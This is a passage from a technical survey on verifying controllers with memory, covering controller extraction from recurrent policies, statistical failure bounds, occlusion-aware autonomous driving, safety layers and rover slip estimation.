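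Lexpop can also search for one controller that works across a family of POMDPs, called a hidden-model POMDP. The members share their states, observations and actions but differ in their probabilities and rewards, and the controller's input doesn't identify which member it is running in. A controller is scored by its value in the member where it does worst. As in pessimistic iterative planning, Lexpop finds that member for the current controller in each round and adds it to the training set. When Hudák and colleagues added random members instead, training became unstable on a drone task.

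RFPG, a solver that improves a controller by following gradients through the whole model, did better than this version of Lexpop on small problems, such as a rover task with 86 states and 6,000 possible models. But on a drone task with 44,000 states and 3,200 models, Lexpop's controllers had 10 nodes and succeeded with probability 0.59 in the worst model, compared with 0.01 for RFPG. In a task with moving obstacles, which has 262,000 states and 400 models, Lexpop scored −87 and RFPG −2,114.

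In the last two tasks, RFPG had to work without memory because its gradients required too much computation for more than one node. These results therefore show that RFPG doesn't scale to such models, but not how good its controllers would be with memory. The comparison is fairer on a task with 45,000 states and 7,056 models, where RFPG kept its memory. Lexpop averaged −171 on that task and RFPG averaged −228.

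A verified value can still be poor. A probability of 0.59 is a large improvement on 0.01, but the controller still fails up to 41% of the time in the worst model.

### Does the number of nodes grow exponentially?

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that the extraction method in Carr and colleagues' 2021 paper relies on discretization, which takes exponentially more computation as the dimension of the hidden state grows. They conclude that such methods work only for small networks and propose estimating the risk of bad actions from sampled hidden states instead.

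Carr and colleagues limit the number of memory nodes by compressing the hidden state before rounding it. The user chooses the width of the compressed state, called the bottleneck, and only codes that actually occur become nodes. (The journal paper uses the same symbol for the width of the bottleneck and the number of nodes.) Without compression, the objection would be decisive, because dividing each of 32 components into three ranges gives 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, nodes. Each component added to the bottleneck still triples the number of possible codes. Hudák and colleagues make a similar criticism of rounding, which they say causes an "exponential blow-up" in the number of nodes.

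Lexpop avoids this growth because the user sets the number of nodes directly. A network with twice as many hidden units can still produce a controller with three nodes. Lexpop's results with 520,000 states show that extraction is useful for problems much larger than toy examples.

However, a small controller may imitate a large network badly. In the task with 7,056 models, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues gave the second network a continuous memory instead of a choice among at most 10 nodes, it performed as well as the original, so the limit on memory had caused the gap. Nobody has measured how many nodes a faithful copy needs as the hidden state grows, because all of Lexpop's policies had the same LSTM size. The extracted controllers are small, contrary to the objection, but an accurate copy may still have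 to be large.

The number of environment states is a more immediate limit. On the navigation grid, the agent and the obstacle can each be in any of c² cells, which gives c⁴ combinations. A second moving obstacle would raise this to c⁶, or 729 million for a 30 × 30 grid, before multiplying by the number of controller nodes. The controller's tables also need an entry for every combination of node and observation. Such tables are feasible for the 158,000 observations of the evade task, but not for raw camera images.

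### The proof does not cover the network

The model checker analyzes only the extracted controller, not the network it came from. Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. An engineer who wants the guarantees has to deploy the controller and use the network only to find it.

The proof covers only the controller, though it can be tempting to deploy the network instead because it often performs slightly better. In Lexpop's largest task, the controller's verified probability of success was 0.58, while the network succeeded in about 61% of simulated runs, which is an unverified estimate.

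Verifying the controller doesn't verify the network, even when the two agree closely. Suppose they choose the same action in 99.9% of steps and disagreements occur independently. Over a run of 100 steps, the probability of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Any run with a disagreement might fail, so if the controller succeeds with probability 0.97, it follows only that the network succeeds with probability at least about 0.875. Even this weaker bound is not proven, because the agreement rate is estimated from sampled runs.

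## Bounding the failure probability of a recurrent policy

An engineer who wants to deploy the network itself, rather than a small controller extracted from it, can run it many times and count the failures. The count gives an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated confidence level. This bound is weaker than a proof about every permitted run, but computing it doesn't require analyzing the network's internals, so the method also works for controllers that are too large for exact methods.

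### What a series of successful runs establishes

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ᵖⁿ. If p were greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be less than δ. After n runs without a failure, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

*Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound to test estimated reachable sets on fresh samples. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. It therefore takes about 3,000 successful runs to show that p is at most 0.001, and about 3 million to show that it is at most 0.000001.

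The bound on p limits the probability that a future run fails, while δ is the chance that the test runs were unusually lucky and the bound is false. Reducing δ from 5% to one in a million takes only 4.6 times as many runs, but reducing the bound on p by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many.

A proof that no permitted run fails removes both kinds of doubt about the model. By contrast, a controller that fails in one run out of a thousand has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand runs.

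The number of test runs needed does not depend on the size of the memory, because the network updates its hidden state as it would in operation and the tester records only whether each run succeeded. For the lunar lander, 3,000 full episodes would take at most 3 million simulated steps. These runs would cover all 1,000 steps of an episode and use the simulator's own physics, whereas the exact proofs stopped at step 10 of a simplified model.

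Runs have to end, however, so checking a requirement with no time limit requires a way to tell when a run can no longer fail. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for statistical model checking, which tests a probabilistic model by random simulation. The simulator can stop a run once it enters a group of states it cannot leave, but detecting such groups may require storing a large part of the state space.

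Budde and colleagues also found that many tools compute confidence intervals that miss the true probability more often than the stated confidence level allows. The textbook Wald interval has zero width when there are no failures, so ten successful runs would give an interval containing only p = 0. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is always sound. Hoeffding's inequality is sound too but gives much wider intervals when failures are rare. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 0.12% with Clopper–Pearson and 2.5% with Hoeffding.

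The test runs must also not be used to choose the controller. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) draws its test episodes independently of both training and model selection for this reason. If an engineer tests 100 controllers on 3,000 runs each and picks one that never failed, the bound has to account for 100 chances of a lucky result, which raises it from 0.1% to ln(100/0.05)/3,000, or about 0.25%.

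### Sampling hidden states instead of runs

When an agent is next to an obstacle, some of the hidden states it could have there may make it move into the obstacle. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of those hidden states do.

The method records pairs of environment state and hidden state while the agent trains, and uses them to train a classifier. The classifier predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a given environment state, meaning that some real history could produce it. For each environment state of interest, the method then samples hidden states at random from the full range of possible values and discards those that the classifier rejects. It feeds each remaining hidden state into the policy with the current observation and counts how often the policy chooses a bad action.

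The guarantee adds up three sources of error:

ε = ê + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on a validation set, ε₁ allows for the limited size of that set, and ε₂ allows for the limited number of hidden states tested. By Hoeffding's inequality, ensuring that the margins ε₁ and ε₂ fail with probability at most δ₁ and δ₂ requires ln(2/δ₁)/(2ε₁²) validation examples and ln(2/δ₂)/(2ε₂²) accepted hidden states. The estimated share should then be within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. For example, a classifier error of 1%, a total margin of 5 percentage points and 99.9% confidence require about 10,400 validation examples and the same number of accepted hidden states.

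The method doesn't need transition probabilities, but it needs access to the true environment state during training. It also assumes discrete states, observations and actions.

### Results for one and two agents

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a grid with fixed obstacles and sees only the adjacent cells. In the second task, two agents must push a box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. Both should push when they stand in front of the box. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies with GRU memory for each task. Their baseline uses the same classifier and computes the share exactly from linear bounds on the network. The table shows their results with a million sampled hidden states and 99% confidence.

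| Task | Hidden units | Exact baseline | Sampling without the classifier | RNN-ProVe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | over 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | not tested | 1.18% | 1.76 |
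| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | not tested | 1.73% | 2.12 |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every case, but this cannot include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data. Feasibility matters because most of the bad decisions found without the classifier on the 4 × 4 grid came from hidden states that the classifier rejects. Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible hidden states exactly on that grid, and the baseline restricted to those states gave 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier.

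In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero, and on the 16 × 16 grid it could be as high as 3.4%. The reported figures imply that 1.64 points of the 2.61-point margin come from the classifier's error rate, which sampling more hidden states would not reduce. The other two terms contribute about 0.49 points each. A Clopper–Pearson interval would shrink the term for sampled hidden states to about 0.07 points.

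For two agents, the method reports the worse agent's share, but the team fails if either agent makes a mistake. If each makes a bad choice 1% of the time, the team may fail up to 2% of the time, depending on how often the mistakes coincide.

In box-pushing on the 10 × 10 grid, the classifier accepted 20,320 of 100,000 hidden states (20%) but 41,061 of 1,000,000 (4%). Independent draws from the same range should be accepted at about the same rate, as they were in navigation. The difference matters because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and the paper does not explain it.

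### What the percentages mean

RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to every accepted region of the hidden space, even if the policy almost never enters it, so these percentages are not probabilities that a run fails. On the 8 × 8 grid, the shortest path takes 14 moves, and a 13% chance of a bad action at each move would cause a collision in about 86% of runs. The policies had performed well in training, so they clearly did not collide that often. A large percentage can therefore identify where a policy is fragile without showing that it often fails there.

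In a discrete environment, an agent that starts with a fixed memory has only a countable number of possible histories, and each produces a single hidden state. The feasible hidden states therefore have zero volume, and random draws would practically never hit one. The classifier accepts about 13% of the draws in navigation because it marks out regions around the recorded hidden states, so the method measures shares of those regions.

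The proof's step from the classifier's error rate to the error in the final share is also weaker than it appears. If, on the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier wrongly rejected feasible hidden states that make up 1.64% of the whole space, and the policy acted badly in all of them, the true share would be about 12%, far outside the stated range. To bound this error, we would need to know how the mistakes are divided between feasible and infeasible states. Validation pairs recorded in the same training run are also not independent, and those recorded early come from a network with different weights unless someone recomputes them.

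RNN-ProVe is therefore more convincing as a way to find weak spots than as a certificate of safety. Simulating complete runs is a simpler way to estimate the overall failure probability, and it needs no classifier. However, such runs seldom reach unusual combinations of place and memory, which RNN-ProVe can test directly.

### Related methods for agents with memory

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, list only one other probabilistic method that covers recurrent networks, the extraction of finite-state controllers by Carr and colleagues. Marzari and colleagues describe recurrent policies, rare events over long runs and transformers as open problems. They also ask when checking each agent separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety.

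*RECREG* (2026) keeps the memory in an automaton that tracks progress on a safety requirement, as Carr and colleagues do. It decides whether to allow the agent's next action with a statistical check, which simulates paths in a learned model of the environment. For a total error of ε with confidence 1 − δ, the check needs 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² paths, or about 3,000 for ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. Half of ε allows for sampling error and the other half for inaccuracies in the learned model.

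*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) analyses networks that generate a sequence one item at a time. Its method follows the possible continuations, drops the least likely ones and bounds the resulting error. The method accounts for the network's dependence on its earlier outputs, but the network does not act in an environment that responds to them.

### When failures are rare

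Three million successful runs show only that the failure probability p is at most about one in a million. Estimating a probability that small takes many more runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% requires 10ʳ⁺² samples, so a probability of one in a million requires 100 million runs. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.8 trillion samples for a margin of one in a million at 95% confidence. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their method becomes computationally demanding when violations are very rare.

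Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and giving the runs that contain them a smaller weight. For example, if a gust that occurs in one run out of a million appears in half of the simulated runs, each of those runs gets a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that related search methods found failures in a commercial trucking system where ordinary random simulation had found none.

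Finding failures is easier than bounding their probability. As *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains, importance sampling can fail if the altered distribution does not cover the original one. If the lander also fails in a rare combination of wind and starting angle that the altered distribution almost never produces, the estimate may look precise but be far too low. When simulations are limited, the standard estimate gives little indication of how reliable it is, so *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples.

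Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into less rare stages. A one-in-a-million failure might be split into six stages, each reached by one in ten of the runs that reached the stage before. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that engineers who test driving systems already use such techniques but consider the large number of variables in a scenario a key limitation. Long runs make this worse. For example, wind that changes at every step adds 1,000 random variables to a 1,000-step run.

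### When the environment changes

All these bounds assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three popular statistical methods and notes that all assume independent samples from one distribution.

Suppose strong wind occurs in 1% of the lander's test runs, and 3,000 successes give a bound of 0.1% on the failure probability. At a site where strong wind always blows, each windy run is 100 times as likely, so the same evidence supports a bound of only 10%. If the test runs included no strong wind, they support no bound for that site. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) mentions a statistical correction for such changes, but it requires knowing how much more or less likely each case has become.

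Changing the controller can also shift the data, because its actions determine which states it encounters. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) treats this as a shift between data collected under an earlier policy and data produced by the current one. A retrained controller therefore needs new test runs, even if the environment stays the same.

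Many runs in a few environments cannot replace a varied sample of environments. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) separates the two by sampling several environments and then several trajectories in each. Its guarantee covers unseen environments only if they come from the same unknown distribution. If a controller succeeds in all 30,000 runs in each of 100 environments, that makes 3 million runs but only 100 independent environments, so the bound on the share of environments in which it is unsafe is still about 3%.

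### Is a probabilistic guarantee enough?

Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification takes too much computation for recurrent policies and is also poorly suited to them. A policy gets the same "unsafe" verdict whether it fails after one strange history or after half of all histories. A failure probability distinguishes these cases, and sampling can estimate it where an exact method times out. This is a good argument when the danger comes from random disturbances whose distribution engineers can measure.

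A statistical bound from random test runs is much weaker against an adversary. Suppose a recurrent policy behaves safely unless it observes one particular sequence of 20 zeros and ones, which it tracks in its hidden state. If each observation is equally likely to be zero or one, the sequence occurs in about one run in a million, and 3,000 test runs have only a 0.3% chance of including it. But someone who knows the sequence and can control the observations can make the policy fail every time. An exact proof of safety would have to cover every sequence the environment model permits, including this one.

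Sampling cannot easily close this gap. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to object to two layers of probability, but show how many samples it would take to remove them. Suppose the safety margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, so that each sample also bounds the margin at nearby inputs. Guaranteeing the margin to within L/10 still takes on the order of 10ᵈ samples in d dimensions. That is 100 million for 8 dimensions and 10³² for 32, the number of hidden units each agent had in the largest box-pushing task.

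## Autonomous vehicles among road users they cannot always see

When a pedestrian on the pavement walks behind a parked van, an approaching car's cameras show only the van for the next few seconds, so the car has to remember her. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions with hidden road users that the robotaxi company Waymo reported to the US road-safety regulator in 2023 and 2024. A bus had hidden a car, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist, and an SUV had hidden another car. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

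Proving that a vehicle will pass a hidden pedestrian safely requires a model of how she may move while hidden, a specification of safe passing, a description of what the cameras can miss, and the set of memories the controller can hold. All four were simpler for the lunar lander: the physics was known, the specification was a limit on tilt, the observations were exact, and the controller's memory consisted of 64 numbers.

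Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list three assumptions that proofs about computer-controlled machines usually make. They assume that the system knows where every relevant object is, at least within some error, that the designer knows every action each agent might take, and that the designer's model of motion is accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. When a pedestrian disappears from the vehicle's view, the first assumption fails and the second becomes harder to justify. A wet road would make the third harder to justify.

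### A stopping rule for a known obstacle

Fulton and colleagues illustrate a proof that does work with a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at m. The car can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

This condition ensures that the car could still stop in time after accelerating for ε seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and makes a new choice every 0.2 seconds. It needs 10 metres to brake to a stop, and the rule forbids it from accelerating within 13.3 metres of the sign.

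The proof holds for any length of time because the rule preserves the inductive invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means the car can always stop before the sign. The proof also holds if a neural network with any kind of memory, or anything else, proposes the acceleration, as long as a program checks the condition and brakes when it isn't met.

However, the rule takes m as given. A real car has to find the sign in its camera images, and for the pedestrian there is no fixed m, because where the car must stop depends on where she might step out.

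### How she may move while hidden

A car can represent a hidden pedestrian by the set of places where she could be. At each step, the car expands this set to include everywhere she could have walked, then removes the space it can see is empty. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) computes over-approximations of such sets on a grid.

The result depends heavily on how fast she can move. Suppose she may be standing just in front of the van, out of sight and 1 metre from the car's path. The car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². To stop by the time she enters its path, the car can be travelling at no more than 4 m/s (14 km/h) if she walks at 1 m/s. The limit falls to 1.5 m/s if she walks briskly, at 2 m/s. If she might run at 4 m/s, the limit is 0.25 m/s, and traffic would practically stop at every parked van.

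Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expected this difficulty in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017; first appeared in 2016). They say it may be impossible even to list the variables a model should contain for a car in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows everything other road users might do, verification reports so many unrealistic failures that it becomes useless. Modelling people's behaviour with probabilities avoids this, but the data and the features the designer chose limit the model's accuracy.

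The problem was still open in 2024, when an IEEE working group published *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out that people cannot model an aspect of the environment they have not thought of. For the van, this might be a child on a scooter who is faster than any pedestrian in the model.

Memory can shrink the set of positions where a car must assume a hidden pedestrian could be. Suppose the car saw her go behind the rear of a van, and she would have to walk 8 metres to come round the front into the car's path. At 2 m/s or less, this takes her at least 4 seconds. A car 4.5 metres long, travelling at 10 m/s and 25 metres short of that point, is past it in 2.95 seconds and doesn't need to slow down for her. It still has to rule out anyone else in front of the van, for instance by remembering that the space was empty a moment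 earlier. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) makes the same point about hidden traffic in general, that tracking the hidden areas would make the predicted sets much smaller without weakening the guarantee.

Forgetting a hidden pedestrian is much less dangerous in a system that treats unseen space as occupied by default. If a car tracks the set of positions where a pedestrian behind a van could be, and then loses that set, it must assume that someone could be anywhere behind the van, so it slows down. A learned policy that loses its memory of the pedestrian may drive on at full speed.

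### What counts as passing safely

Leahy and colleagues give the example requirement "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Read literally, it no longer applies when a van hides the pedestrian from the car. A usable specification has to refer to the pedestrian's actual position, whether or not the car can see them.

Seshia and colleagues recommend system-level specifications, such as requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object while the car is moving. This requirement does not refer to cameras or neural networks, so it can be written without defining what a pedestrian looks like. It applies only while the car is moving because a pedestrian could otherwise violate it by walking up to a stationary car.

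Even this version may be impossible to meet if the hidden pedestrian can do anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced a widely used set of safe-distance rules, discusses a child hidden behind a parked car. It concludes that driving becomes unnaturally defensive without further assumptions about the hidden person, so it defines reasonable speeds for road users who cannot see each other. According to *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2021), most methods for hidden road users adopted this model's notion of blame, in which a car is safe if it doesn't cause a collision. A proof that a car is safe in this sense could hold even in a run where the car hits a child who ran out faster than the assumed limit.

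One could instead specify a rate, such as fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. Leahy and colleagues note that testing such a requirement on the road would mean operating unverified cars for a long time. Engineers would have to divide the requirement into separate ones for the sensors, the planner and the brakes, then prove that these parts together achieve the rate. In the pedestrian example, the sensors must detect her, the planner must select a lower speed and the brakes must slow the car. Leahy and colleagues think verifying any one part may be feasible, but connecting the proofs is hard because each describes the world in different terms.

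### What the cameras can miss

A proof that the vehicle follows the stopping rule has to connect the pixels from its camera to the positions and speeds in the rule, but nobody has a mathematical definition of which images contain a person.

For a car that tracks hidden people, the most damaging mistake is to register empty space where someone is standing. The tracker then removes that person from the set of possibilities, so all its later computations start from the wrong set. Nyberg and colleagues exclude this mistake by assuming perfect perception of everything in the line of sight. They suggest treating a margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would cover small errors about where the view ends. The margin would not help if the network failed to detect a pedestrian in full view before she walked behind a van.

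Fulton and colleagues name object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist while out of sight, as a property that should be verified in vision systems. They also explain why the available tools don't fit the task. Tools for proving properties over time work best on models with few variables, such as 10 to 15 differential equations for a car or a quadcopter. Tools for verifying image-recognition networks can handle far more dimensions, but they don't account for time. Verifying that the car responds correctly to the pedestrian requires both capabilities, because the car has to recognize her in one image and act on that many images later.

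### Letting an opponent choose the errors

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) puts a bound on perception errors and considers the worst errors within it. The controller acts on an estimate x + e, where x is the true state and e is the error. An imaginary opponent chooses e and any disturbance, such as wind, at every moment to try to make the system fail.

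Let l(x) be a measure of safety in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or less if the system has failed. V(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run. At the end, V equals l. In a version with short time steps, one then works backwards:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(x′, t + Δt) },

where x′ is the next state if the controller acts on x + e. If V is positive at the start, no sequence of permitted errors leads to a failure. As the steps become infinitely short, this turns into the differential equation that gives the method its name.

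Suppose a car starts a whole number of metres from a line and moves forward 1 metre per step whenever it estimates that at least 2 metres remain. With errors of up to 0.5 metres, it stops 1 metre short. With errors of up to 1 metre, the opponent can make 1 metre look like 2, and the car drives onto the line.

In one case study, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from images from a camera on the wing. The safety computation used a three-dimensional grid of about a million points (101 per dimension) and took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor. It proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds, provided the network's errors stay within bounds that contained 99.68% of the errors measured on simulated test images.

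If the camera took ten images per second and the errors were independent, the other 0.32% would give a 20-second run a 47% chance of at least one error outside the bounds. One such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

The second case study is a rover that drives around obstacles in the dark at 1 m/s. Its possible position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. A network trained to imitate a conventional planner steers the rover. Bounding the network's outputs on a grid of 100 million points took about 30 minutes, and computing V took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the result to determine how long the rover can safely leave its lights off.

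For the conventional planner, 10,000 simulated runs from each grid state, with random errors, missed many unsafe states that the opponent had found. In a separate comparison of the states from which a rover could hit an obstacle, the set-propagation tool NNV produced regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those computed on the grid. The gap widened over longer runs, as over-approximation errors accumulated in NNV but not on the grid.

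The grid's weakness is its size. The rover's grid has 100 points in each of four dimensions (two position coordinates, heading and time), and each further dimension with 100 points makes the grid 100 times larger. Modelling the car and the pedestrian requires at least three more dimensions, one for the car's speed and two for the pedestrian's position. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of points, the 20-second computation would take 231 days and the 30-minute one 57 years. A coarser grid would take less time but be less accurate.

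The method also does not model a controller's memory, because the action depends only on the current estimate. One could add the hidden state to x, but even two grid points for each of 32 hidden units would multiply the number of grid points by 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

An error bound works for a simple explicit memory. If the car stores where it last saw the pedestrian and she moves at no more than 2 m/s, the stored position is wrong by at most 2 metres after one second and 6 metres after three. The rover's error in the dark grows in the same way. But a learned policy might behave as though there were no pedestrian, and a bound on her position does not cover that mistake.

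### What a driving policy can remember

The last part of the proof deals with the set of possible memories, and its difficulty depends on how the car stores them. Nyberg and colleagues use an explicit set of possible states for hidden road users. Each entry has a known meaning, and the update rule guarantees that the set is large enough if perception is correct, so the memory needs no further analysis.

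A transformer that reads a fixed number of past images has no direct access to earlier ones. Suppose it receives the last 2 seconds of video and has no other memory. Once the pedestrian has been hidden for more than 2 seconds, the transformer's input contains no image of her. It can then take her into account only if she left some other trace, for example if the car had already slowed down. We can therefore show without a solver that such a policy may fail when she stays behind the van for 3 seconds.

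A recurrent policy could remember her for longer, but its hidden state may be very large. A hidden state with 256 numbers for each cell of a 200 × 200 map of the street would contain about 10 million numbers, 160,000 times as many as that of the lander's controller. Even for the lander, the exact proofs stopped after ten steps.

Besides size, another obstacle is that proving the policy never forgets the pedestrian would require finding every hidden state that can arise after she walks behind the van. These states depend on her clothes, the light and everything else in the earlier images, so describing them requires a description of the images the cameras can produce, which is missing.

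Some driving systems reason in language. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) includes instructions to make one update per observation, ground beliefs in that observation, and use past experience only from a long-term store. People can read such a memory and more easily notice when a pedestrian is missing from it, but the model may not follow the instructions.

### A verified safety layer

Engineers could avoid verifying the learned policy by placing a simple checker between it and the controls. The checker allows the policy's proposed action only if the car could still stop safely afterwards, and otherwise applies the brakes. The stopping rule for the sign works this way, and the proof about it doesn't involve the policy.

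Nyberg and colleagues extend this idea to hidden road users. In each 0.2-second planning cycle, their planner searches for a trajectory that suits the expected traffic and leaves the car with an emergency stop that avoids every position a visible or hidden road user could reach. If it finds none, the car carries out the emergency stop from the previous cycle. By induction, the car has a safe plan at every later cycle, however long it drives, provided it had one at the start and the computed sets of reachable positions cover everything other road users might do.

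A one-dimensional simulation tested the planner on a car approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s. The car's view shrinks from 50 to 15 metres, and another car may be stopped on the other side. With a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop within 15 metres only if its speed is at most about 11.3 m/s. A planner that ignored hidden traffic couldn't stop in time. Adding a checker prevented the collision but caused emergency braking even when the road was clear. The complete method slowed down early, and the checker didn't have to intervene.

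Such a layer can keep track of the pedestrian. Under Nyberg and colleagues' definitions, a road user who leaves the field of view joins the set of hidden road users, so the layer would still account for her even if the learned policy had lost track of her. However, they implemented this only for cars in a single lane, and their guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, so it might not cover a pedestrian who steps out where the car has right of way.

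Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, replace the worst case with a probability. Let Ψ be the probability that the car gets through the next few seconds without a collision, and 1 − ε the lowest acceptable value. Their layer allows an acceleration only if

dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε)).

If the required probability is 0.90 and the current probability, Ψ, is 0.93, Ψ may fall by at most 0.006 per second. If Ψ is 0.85, the car must act so that Ψ rises by at least 0.01 per second. Wang and colleagues prove that this condition keeps Ψ above the required probability if Ψ starts above it and the layer can always satisfy the condition.

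They tested the layer in the driving simulator CARLA, where pedestrians step out from behind a parked truck at random times and walk at 1 m/s. The table gives the share of 50 runs that had no collision and the average travel time for three starting distances. TransFuser is a learned driving policy. The predictive controller plans for the worst case in which a hidden pedestrian walks out at up to 1 m/s.

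| Method | 180 m | 120 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic layer | 0.98 in 26.9 s | 0.98 in 23.5 s | 1.00 in 11.2 s |
| Braking at any risk | 1.00 in 55.5 s | 0.98 in 31.4 s | 0.98 in 22.6 s |
| Worst-case predictive controller | 0.94 in 38.3 s | 0.90 in 29.2 s | 0.82 in 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 0.53 in 33.8 s | 0.70 in 19.1 s | 0.80 in 8.3 s |

TransFuser collided in up to 47% of runs, possibly because the scene differed from its training data. The probabilistic layer did much better, but it was only required to succeed with a probability of 0.90 or 0.95, which would be far too low for a real street. With one collision in 50 runs, the true probability of success could be as low as 0.91 at 95% confidence.

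The predictive controller should have avoided every collision, yet it collided in 6 to 18% of runs. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these collisions to its inaccurate model of the car's motion. An accurate model is the third assumption on Fulton and colleagues' list, and this assumption can fail in a proof about a verified layer as easily as in any other proof.

The probabilistic layer also has no memory of the pedestrian. It looks up Ψ in a table by the car's position and speed, so the value is the same whether or not the car has just seen someone walk behind the truck. This matters little in the simulation, where someone crosses every few seconds. On a quiet street, a table based on average traffic would give a low risk estimate just after a pedestrian disappeared behind the truck, when the actual risk was high.

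A safety layer can remove the need to verify that the whole driving policy avoids hitting a pedestrian hidden behind a van, but only if the layer keeps its own record of her or assumes that someone is always behind the van. The proof still depends on how fast she can move, how well the car brakes and whether the cameras detected her. If the layer gets its list of pedestrians from a neural network that combines images over time, the proof must again cover that network's memory.

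## Planetary rovers on unfamiliar terrain

The car's stopping rule assumes a known braking rate, which engineers can measure on a test track. They can't test a planetary rover on the ground it will cross, because its wheels are usually the first to touch it. How well the ground supports and grips the wheels becomes clear only as the rover drives, so a controller that adapts to the ground has to remember how the rover moved over the last few metres.

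### Ground that the cameras cannot judge

When a wheel turns in loose sand, part of its rotation digs instead of moving the rover forward. Engineers measure this as slip,

s = 1 − d/w,

where d is the distance the rover travels and w is the distance its wheels roll. If the wheels roll 10 cm while the rover advances 4 cm, the slip is 0.6. A rover that spins its wheels on the spot has a slip of 1.

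The rover has to compare its positions at two different times to estimate slip, so a single observation is not enough. The estimate is unreliable over short distances. If each position estimate can be off by 2 cm, the measured distance can be off by 4 cm, so a slip estimate based on 10 cm of rolling can be wrong by 0.4. Over a metre of rolling, the error is at most 0.04. However, a longer memory makes the estimate respond more slowly to changes in slip. If the wheels grip perfectly for 90 cm and then spin in place for the last 10 cm, the average slip over the metre is only 0.1.

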